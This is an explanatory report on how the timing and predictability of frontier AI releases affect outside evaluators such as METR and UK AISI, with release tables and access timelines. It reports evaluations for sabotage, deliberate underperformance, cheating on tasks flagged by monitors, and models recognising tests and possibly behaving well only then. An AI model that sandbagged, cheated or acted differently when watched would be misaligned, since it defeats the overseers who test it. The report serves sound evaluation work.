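# How Predictable Frontier Model Release Schedules Affect Outside Evaluators

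## Release schedules, outside evaluators and what "predictable" means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the best available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models. Together they launch a new one every few weeks, sometimes on an announced date and sometimes without public warning. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak security. When the developer gives evaluators access before the public launch, their work is called pre-deployment evaluation.

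A known, regular release timetable might help outside evaluators do better work, because an evaluator who knows the date can free up staff and computing power for it. But a date that cannot move may cut testing short, and several companies may pick the same week. The effect depends largely on when in a model's life the evaluator gets access, and on what "predictable" means.

### The life of a model, and where outsiders get in

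During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Outside evaluators can start testing on these, and OpenAI says it has given evaluators early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Early access gives evaluators more time, but the model may change before launch, so their results may not apply to the version people use. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, has considered doing most of its work on such "proxy" models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, UK AISI said that how similar a proxy must be to the final model is an open scientific question.

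Internal deployment comes next, when the company's own staff use the model, often well before the public sees it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that several of the worst risks already exist at this stage. Thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent pursuing the wrong goal can sabotage research inside the company. A test just before public launch comes too late to address these risks during internal use, and even a reliable public launch calendar gives no dates for internal deployment. Outside evaluators seldom get access this early, but METR's first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

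Some models then go through a limited preview, like the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). (A system card is the developer's document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) OpenAI briefed the US government on the models and, at the government's request, opened them to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, with general release to follow "in the coming weeks". METR published its evaluation the same day. GPT-5.6 therefore had two launch dates, and an evaluator aiming to publish before "the launch" would have had to find out which date that meant.

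Most evaluators first get access to a model at its public launch. Brundage and colleagues found that most have only the access of an ordinary user, and that a select few get earlier or deeper access.

The model may keep changing after that. OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, for users of the ChatGPT app. Users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex stayed on the July version under the same name. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran a succession of different systems under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. For testers, changes like these are effectively new releases, but a list of launch dates won't include them.

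Finally, the developer retires the model, and nobody outside can run it unless its weights are public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent replication needs access to the same model even after a newer one has replaced it. Evaluators therefore have to plan around retirement dates too.

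### Four groups of evaluators

Much of evaluators' work is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. At UK AISI, subject experts do this by working with a model directly. Sometimes they follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, and sometimes they get only a broad goal ("make a lot of money") and see how far the model will help them. Red-teaming takes many hours of skilled work, so it covers less than automated evaluation, where software runs a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers.

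METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are among the private evaluators that work with developers under agreement. I will call this group contracted evaluators, although "contracted" can be misleading.

The contract governs access and secrecy, and it need not involve a fee. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free model access and computing credit from them. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a second version it calls "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions based on non-public information.

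Apollo Research looks for deception and similar behaviour. It argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that questioning a model is becoming less adequate for this, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use and adapt to it. SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. All three need, above all, developers who will keep giving them access. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told the news site Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

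Government bodies, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), have had some of the deepest access before launch. They can also draw on national security expertise that private groups lack. UK AISI's requirements include a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off safeguards, regular talks with the developer's technical staff, and enough time to check its results and report back before launch. It also designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives, so it benefits from early notice.

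Bounty hunters and independent red-teamers work alone or in small teams to find flaws, often jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). A developer that runs a bounty programme pays for the flaws that matter. Brundage and colleagues value these programmes for the steady scrutiny they bring from a wide pool of people, and regard legal protection for good-faith researchers as essential. Testers need access to the model, rules on what they may try, and someone at the company who will act on their reports. If a programme covers only the public product, they cannot start work before launch day.

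Academics also mostly use the public product, and because a study may run for months, they need it to stay the same. Brundage and colleagues list several obstacles: very low query limits, updates that invalidate earlier results partway through an evaluation, and providers that silently switch to a weaker version under heavy load. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on the public version can also hide what the underlying model can do. A model's stability after launch may therefore matter more to academics than its launch date.

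### Five things that "predictable" runs together

The access window is the period before launch when an evaluator can use a model. Advance notice is how far ahead an evaluator learns that a model or an access window is coming. Regularity is how little the gaps between successive releases vary. Pace is the number of releases in a given period, however they are spaced. All four can be measured, and a developer can change any one while leaving the others largely unchanged.

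Predictability also depends on who receives notice. A launch with no advance public notice of its date may not surprise an evaluator who has had the model for weeks. But even in an organisation that has been told privately, most people may not know. METR (2026) restricts knowledge of unreleased models, including evaluation timelines, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. UK AISI also uses codenames, for the companies and for each testing exercise.

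Complaints about release schedules tend to mix these up. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they had to share one access point with a usage cap. Those complaints are about the access window and resources, which more regular launch dates would not fix.

Two invented calendars show how far apart the five can come. Each has six launches in 210 days, so the pace is identical.

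| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between launches (days) | 42, 42, 42, 42, 42 | 15, 80, 25, 70, 20 |
| Average gap | 42 days | 42 days |
| Standard deviation of the gaps | 0 days | about 27 days |
| Public notice | all six dates, months ahead | none |
| Private notice before access starts | none beyond the public dates | 30 days, to three evaluators |
| Access window for those three evaluators | 3 days | 28 days |

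Calendar A is perfectly regular but leaves almost no time to test. The three evaluators can write their tasks and settle their legal terms months ahead, but they have each model for only three days. UK AISI's lightest tier of testing, which is fully automated, takes one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Under Calendar B, nobody could guess the next date from the previous ones, but the evaluators get a month's warning and then four weeks with the model. Three of the gaps between releases are shorter than the access window, however, so the evaluators have two models to test at once three times in the period.

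The ranking reverses for an academic or a bounty hunter. Neither gets early access under either calendar, so the length of the window doesn't matter to them. Calendar A is better for them because it at least lets them plan for launch day, whereas all six releases under Calendar B come as a surprise. Even in a made-up case with no rival developers and no missed deadlines, then, whether predictable releases help depends on the type of evaluator.

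### The state of direct evidence

A limited search in December 2026, covering preprints from 2025 onward and the wider web, found no study that measures how the predictability of releases affects outside evaluators, though one may exist. The closest work measures or models related subjects.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for AI evaluation over 40 monthly rounds, with six model developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 customer segments. The simulation could in principle be used for experiments on timing, but the case study varies whether a benchmark's contents are public or secret. The simulated evaluator scores every developer in every round, so it never runs late.

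*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that chooses how long to give software defenders a new model before attackers can have it, weighing the added protection against the disadvantages of delay. In this game, defenders get a head start only if they receive the model before attackers do, which supports the general idea that the order of access matters separately from the decision to release. But the defenders use their early access to patch software, and the game has no equivalent of an evaluator who needs time to reach a finding.

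Two other empirical studies come close to this question. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports that 87% of the developers' own evaluation results in its data appeared at release and 13% afterwards, some of them a year and a half later. These figures don't cover outside evaluators' results. *Audit Cards* (2025) includes interviews with third-party evaluators, but the interviews are about how to report an evaluation.

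The gap exists partly because a direct study would need records of when each evaluator learned of each model, which the confidentiality rules at METR and UK AISI keep secret. The contracts are mostly private too. Even information on the length of access is patchy. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked, warns that many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. Even with full records, it would be hard to isolate the effect of notice. A developer that gives plenty of notice may also give long windows and good technical support, so better evaluations could follow the notice without being caused by it.

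The case for or against predictable releases has to rest on weaker material: partial records of access in system cards and evaluators' reports, reasoning about workloads of the kind the two calendars illustrate, and research on financial disclosure and software security. Companies in those two fields have for decades published results or patches on dates known in advance. Stock analysts and system administrators do different work from people who test AI models, so a finding about them applies to evaluators only where the mechanism is the same, as when the same few readers have too many announcements to read on one day.

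## How regular and how well announced frontier releases have been

Developers record their launches in public changelogs and release notes, so anyone can work out how frequent and regular the launches have been. Public notice is harder to establish because it depends on what a company said before each launch, often in a post or an interview. These records don't show what notice evaluators received privately.

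The dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and the dated release list on its research pages, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and Google's Gemini API changelog (2026). For comparison, the last column covers Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose Kimi models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Its dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, except for the Kimi K3 date. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, shows that Kimi K3 was out by 22 July 2026.

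A model launch counts as a frontier release if the developer presented the model as the most capable general-purpose one it offered customers at the time. The release date is the developer's launch date, even if the model launched as a preview.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (from 24 Feb) | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 24 Feb | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar | |
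| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3, 16 Apr | Opus 4, 22 May | none | |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug | Opus 4.1, 5 Aug; Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep | none | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1, 13 Nov; GPT-5.2, 11 Dec | Opus 4.5, 24 Nov | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 Nov |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5, 24 Apr | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr; Opus 4.8, 28 May; Fable 5, 9 Jun | none | Kimi K2.6, 20 Apr |
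| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6, 9 Jul; GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep | none by 3 Sep | Kimi K3, by 22 Jul |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | none by 4 Nov | Fable 5.2, 9 Nov | Gemini 4, in use by 23 Nov | |

OpenAI's column stops at 4 November 2026. Moonshot's covers only November 2025 to July 2026.

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The rule leaves out Google's Flash models, which Google markets as smaller and faster, coding models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricts to approved organisations. GPT-6 Astra is a borderline case because on 3 September OpenAI opened it only to enterprise customers in Daybreak, its programme for security defenders. Other paying users were to follow within days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

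This section counts previews as releases because Google would otherwise have almost no flagship releases. Gemini 3 Pro never left preview. Google shut it down on 9 March 2026, less than four months after launch, and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview. The 25 March date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a preview date, taken from the model's full name, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25". The stable version followed on 17 June.

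### Measuring regularity

The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how irregular a release schedule is. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between successive launches divided by the mean gap. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing it by the mean allows a comparison between fast and slow product lines, because a ten-day spread is small for a model that appears once a year and large for one that appears every month. The CV is 0 for a perfectly regular schedule and would be about 1 if launches came at random, with the same chance every day.

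Anthropic's Opus line makes a good worked example because it has a run of six launches under one name. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. (The last two are missing from the table above because Anthropic was by then selling Fable as its top model.)

- Gaps: 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days
- Mean: 302 ÷ 5 = 60.4 days
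- Distances from the mean: +12.6, +9.6, −18.4, −3.4 and −0.4
- Standard deviation: √(601.2 ÷ 5) = 11.0 days
- CV: 11.0 ÷ 60.4 = 0.18

That is fairly regular. Suppose an outside evaluator had used nothing but these dates, and after each launch had predicted that the next gap would equal the average of the gaps so far:

| Model | Predicted gap (days) | Actual gap (days) | Model arrived early by |
|---|---|---|---|
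| Opus 4.7 | 73.0 | 70 | 3.0 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 71.5 | 42 | 29.5 days |
| Opus 5 | 61.7 | 57 | 4.7 days |
| Opus 5.5 | 60.5 | 60 | 0.5 days |

The average error is a little over nine days, about as long as UK AISI's lightest tier of testing. Three of the four predictions would have been accurate enough to plan staff leave around. The other would have been useless, because an evaluator who had kept the last week of June free for Opus 4.8 would have found that customers had been using it for a month. All four models arrived earlier than predicted, which is worse than arriving late for an evaluator who still has tests to build.

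OpenAI's releases are much harder to predict. The eight gaps between them in the release table range from 28 to 113 days, and the same forecasting rule is off by 28 days on average.

| Series | Number of gaps | Mean gap (days) | Standard deviation (days) | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 5.5 | 5 | 60.4 | 11.0 | 0.18 |
| Anthropic flagships | 10 | 62.3 | 21.2 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI flagships | 8 | 69.1 | 26.7 | 0.39 |
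| Claude Opus and Fable together, from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2 | 8 | 43.8 | 19.7 | 0.45 |

The irregular Calendar B in the invented example has a CV of 0.65. Real flagship launches are more regular than that, but less regular than a fixed timetable.

I wouldn't put much weight on the CV of 0.18, because it comes from five gaps and depends on where the series starts. Going back to Opus 4 in May 2025 adds a gap of 111 days and raises the CV to 0.29. The choice of product line matters even more. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a more capable model than any Opus, only twelve days after Opus 4.8. Someone forecasting only Opus launches would have seen a regular pattern but missed the most important Claude release of the summer. Counting the two lines together raises the CV to 0.45.

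The gaps between Moonshot's releases look the most regular, at 82 days, 83 days and then at most 93. But three gaps, one of them inexact, are too few to distinguish a regular schedule from chance.

### Pace, and why counts differ

Flagship launches have sped up less than people generally think. OpenAI's average gap between launches was 72 days up to December 2025 and 67 days from then to September 2026. Anthropic's was 68 days up to November 2025 and 58 days afterwards. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a flagship about every 26 days from 24 February to the end of 2025, and about every 25 days from January to 3 September 2026.

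Most of the growth has been in other releases. Anthropic launched Claude models on six days in 2025 and on thirteen days in 2026 by 9 November, counting Sonnet, Haiku and the restricted Mythos models. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with three more launches in under eight weeks, and GPT-6.1 Sol came out one week after GPT-6 Sol. Google's Flash line has accelerated most clearly. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May 2026, and the next three versions followed at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that the company was aiming for "almost a monthly cadence", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

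Evaluators can't ignore the smaller models. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of runs on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It was also Google's best-performing model on a widely watched index of AI capability. If a "small" model is the strongest one a company offers, counting only flagships understates evaluators' work.

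Published counts disagree mainly because some include all models and others only flagships. Google's record in the summer of 2026 supports both "four models in 106 days" and "no new Pro model since February". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI as falling behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, which makes more sense for all models than for flagships. Google alone launched three Flash versions between GPT-5.6 and Astra. Among flagships, Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6, while Anthropic took 84 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

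Release counts also depend on what a database lists. Epoch AI lists model versions, so Claude Opus 4.6 has at least five rows, one for each setting of how long the model may reason. Counting each row as a release would count that launch at least five times.

Release dates also depend on which kind of access counts as a release. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026, while OpenAI's changelog gives 24 April, when outside software developers could first connect to it. A one-day difference hardly affects a CV, but for GPT-5.3 Codex the difference is 19 days, from 5 to 24 February, which is longer than some access windows. Fable 5's date is ambiguous for another reason, because Anthropic launched it on 9 June and then restored access on 1 July, after the US government lifted a restriction.

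### How much notice the public gets

Past launches fall roughly into four groups.

| Public notice | Example | Known beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months ahead, vague date | GPT-5 | "Months" away, in February 2025 | Launched 7 August 2025 |
| Months ahead, vague date | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Due in June 2026 | Still not out on 3 September |
| A few days ahead, exact date | GPT-5.6 | Date posted on 7 July 2026 | Launched 9 July |
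| Yearly event | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Date of the Google I/O conference | Launched 19 May 2026 |
| None found | Claude Opus 5.5 | No entry in Anthropic's release notes | Launched 22 September 2026 |

Early notice tends to be vague and can be wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2025 that GPT-5 was months away, and it was released almost six months later. OpenAI announced its o3 model 117 days before releasing it, by Epoch AI's dates. Neither announcement would have helped an evaluator choose a week. Google named a month for Gemini 3.5 Pro but missed it. By late July the company was promising the model "as soon as it's ready", and in September its website still listed it as "coming soon", according to Shao.

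When developers give no date, outsiders make their own guesses, which can differ by months. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4*, a forecast from the summer of 2026, put the median date for general availability at 15 June 2027, with a 10% chance of release before 15 March. The forecast was based on the start of training on 21 July, typical testing times and organisational upheaval at Google. 9to5Google looked at past releases and predicted November or December 2026. By 23 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) listed one Gemini 4 model, Neon, as available in preview in a security tool. A preview of one model doesn't settle when the flagship will be generally available, but 9to5Google's simpler guess was much closer. An evaluator relying on FutureSearch's forecast would have expected to have the winter free.

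Exact release dates come late. OpenAI announced on a Tuesday that GPT-5.6 would launch that Thursday, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI says powerful new model to launch publicly on July 9*. Two days is not enough time to build a new test. However, the public notice is weak evidence of what evaluators knew, because METR had already published its evaluation during the limited preview.

Yearly events give the longest notice of an exact release date, but not of which model will be released. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash at Google I/O in May 2026 (*100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026), but not 3.5 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing power per answer, at its developer conference on 6 October 2025. An evaluator could reasonably keep those weeks clear and still prepare for the wrong model. Most launches in the release table also happened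 outside such events, so conference dates would be of limited use for predicting releases.

Anthropic's release notes first mention each Claude model on the day it launches, though executives may have dropped hints elsewhere and some evaluators will have known privately. The same notes give about two months' warning before a model is retired. On 5 June 2026, for example, Anthropic set 5 August as the last day for Opus 4.1. It gives this warning because customers' software stops working when a model disappears. Customers lose little when a better model launches unannounced, so there is less commercial pressure to give the advance notice that evaluators would want.

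Google's Flash models don't fit neatly into any of the groups. Pichai publicly set a monthly target, so people knew roughly how often to expect a new version but not the dates. This is what we earlier called notice about pace. It may be more useful to someone maintaining an automated test suite than two days' warning of a single launch, because they know the suite has to be ready to run every few weeks.

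### Why developers keep dates quiet

Competition is the clearest influence on the release dates. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI followed 23 days later with GPT-5.2, which 9to5Mac describes as a "code red" release in response to Gemini. It came 28 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest gap in OpenAI's column. A company that wants to react this quickly has good reason not to commit to a timetable. Announcing a date also gives rivals time to respond.

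It is less clear how often companies actually time their launches around a rival's. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* noted that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same Thursday as GPT-5.6. OpenAI had announced the date two days earlier, so Meta may have matched it deliberately, but it may equally have chosen the date weeks before. Anthropic and OpenAI also launched models on the same day twice in 2026, on 5 February and 22 September. Between January and 9 November, a period of 223 weekdays, Anthropic had thirteen launch days and OpenAI had at least nine. If both companies had picked weekdays at random, the chance of two or more shared days would still be about one in ten, so the coincidences are weak evidence that either company times its launches against the other.

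Even a private release date is risky because it can leak, which is why METR and UK AISI use codenames. A public date can also turn ordinary development trouble into news. According to Shao, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash. Because Pichai had mentioned June, this became part of a story about a missed deadline rather than one about a company being selective.

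Developers can't hide a date in technical documentation either. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an automated feed of Google's changelog, copied the 3 December entry on the day it appeared.

Computing capacity is another source of uncertainty. People cited by the Journal said that Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. In July, while training Gemini 4, its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", Google said its computing supply remained constrained. The reporting attributes 3.5 Pro's delay to weak candidate models and doesn't say whether competition for chips from Gemini 4 and paying customers contributed. Either way, Google couldn't have known in spring how many attempts it would need.

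Testing is uncertain in the same way, because a developer doesn't know what its safety tests will find until it runs them. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Governments can also hold up a launch. GPT-5.6 went on general release only after testing and meetings with US officials, according to an Axios report relayed by Hürriyet Daily News. To be honest about a date published months ahead, a developer would have to attach conditions, such as "if the tests go well and the government doesn't object". Most of those conditions have been met by two days before launch, which is probably why the public hears then.

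Some of these reasons apply much less to private notice. A confidentiality agreement can keep a date from rivals and the press, and an evaluator can work with a provisional date as long as the developer says when it changes. The uncertainty about computing and test results remains, but the developer's own staff face the same uncertainty and have to plan around a provisional date too.

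## How long evaluators get before launch and what they can do in that time

Even an evaluator who has known a launch date for months needs time with the model. Published figures for that time are hard to compare because some cover the whole period from an evaluator's first access to the public launch, while others cover only the days it could use the model or the days it spent testing. For example, an evaluator might get a model four weeks before launch, lose access after three weeks, and spend part of those three weeks waiting for the developer to answer questions.

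The table below lists these measures separately. The figures for UK AISI and Apollo Research come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, come from METR's own report. The other windows come from miclchen's list, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. GPT-4 and o1-preview are included for historical context. A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure.

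| Model | Launch | Evaluator | First access before launch | Length of access | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before | – | – |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 9 days | – | 6 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 Feb 2025 | METR | – | – | Mostly 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | – |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | – | – | 3 weeks |
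| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 28 days | – | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than 1 week | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | METR | 15 days | – | 10 days to a preliminary report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | – | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | US CAISI | – | 1 week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | 3 working days |
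| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | US CAISI | – | 1 week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | About 3 weeks | – | 8 days |

No row has a figure in every column. Sources can also differ on the same test. For o3, the work took 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR's report. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but that isn't clear from the sentence miclchen quotes.

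The time from an evaluator's first access to a model's launch can be longer than the time spent testing. SecureBio tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints over eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. The model launched about two weeks later, which was about three weeks after SecureBio first had access.

### GPT-5

GPT-5 has the longest run-up in the table for which both dates are public. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August.

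METR examined three dangers: that GPT-5 could greatly speed up AI research, acquire resources and keep itself running without human control, or sabotage work inside the developer. For the first two, it relied heavily on the model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

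A model can also score low because it is deliberately underperforming. METR used AI software to check GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this and concluded that it was unlikely. The review did find many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She said this access and better evaluation science had made the evaluation more meaningful. The three weeks alone can't explain the improvement, because METR also had the reasoning and the checklist.

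It is unclear whether METR still had access to GPT-5 in the last six days before launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to the model was more than two weeks and at most three. That fits better with access that ended around 1 August than with access until launch. The EU's code of practice calls 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. There were 20 working days from 10 July to the day before launch, but only 17 up to the day of METR's preliminary results.

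OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing finished after broad internal deployment. Access four weeks before the public launch was therefore too late for METR to finish testing before OpenAI's staff were widely using the model.

### Claude Opus 4.6

UK AISI had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6. The institute focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when used inside an AI company, and compared the model with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic published the findings in its system card.

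UK AISI found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, against about 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this good behaviour harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for the older models. But when UK AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. A model that can recognise a test without mentioning it might behave well only because it has recognised the test.

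UK AISI acknowledged this problem and said it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and one route to harm. In three days, it was able to run an existing kind of test and compare models, but the findings don't extend to other kinds of misbehaviour. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. That left eight working days before launch, though Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than that, according to miclchen. In preliminary tests it found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much more about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, it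 asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

UK AISI rarely saw the model mention being tested, while Apollo often did. The two groups used different scenarios and possibly different checkpoints, so their findings don't contradict each other. They show that a result from one short test may not carry over to another.

Apollo could only find out how Opus 4.6 reacted to its tests by running them, so knowing the launch date in advance would not have helped with that. But Apollo had already raised evaluation awareness as a concern with Sonnet 4.5 the previous September, as Charnock and colleagues note, and could in principle have started on more realistic tests then, if it had the staff and money. More days with the model would have helped more directly, though Apollo didn't say how many it needed.

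### What takes the time

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually detailed.

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gains access to the model's reasoning and sends OpenAI its questions |
| 7 | A second checkpoint arrives |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is final |
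| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | METR publishes its report |

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but the results in its report date from after the warning on 12 November, except where it refers to an early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days to collect the main results for its preliminary report. It had to repeat its measurements, but the earlier work still helped because METR had its software running and had learned how the model behaved.

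The first job in any evaluation is to connect the test software to the model. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no setting for requesting several answers at once, so METR's software used more tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each action. METR raised its limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever used. Evaluators who test hacking skills must also make sure the model can't leave the test environment. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, meant to run one set of tests without internet access, but a configuration mistake let the models go online.

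The evaluator then has to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. The result depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have understated the danger, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

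More elaborate software doesn't always help. When METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness, it estimated a time horizon of under an hour, against about 2 hours 40 minutes with its usual software, though it couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks. The test didn't change the headline figure, but METR had to run it to know that it wasn't underestimating the model.

Building new tasks takes even longer. Evaluators need them when a model solves most of the old ones or, as with Opus 4.6, recognises them as tests. METR had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, and it scored two of these by hand. Cost can be an obstacle to building cybersecurity tasks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular test, built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000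 to $100,000.

Evaluators also have to repeat runs, because a model may fail a task once and pass it the next time. This is where usage caps matter most. METR's main results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included 385 runs on its longer tasks. Suppose each run used 5 million tokens, the point beyond which METR saw only modest gains, and the developer capped use at 1 million tokens a minute:

- Total: 385 × 5 million = 1.925 billion tokens
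- One evaluator with the whole cap: 1,925 minutes, or about 32 hours
- Three evaluators sharing the cap equally: about 4 days each
- One evaluator whose runs all used the full 32 million tokens: about 8.6 days

The cap in this calculation is hypothetical, and most runs would use less than the full budget. But the calculation shows that two evaluators with the same week of access could complete very different amounts of work. If a bug forces them to start again, the one sharing the cap probably won't finish within the week.

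Reviewers then have to read what the model did. An automated monitor flagged 27 of METR's 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks, and leaving them out raised its estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change affected METR's conclusion about risk, because all the estimates were far below the level that would have worried it.

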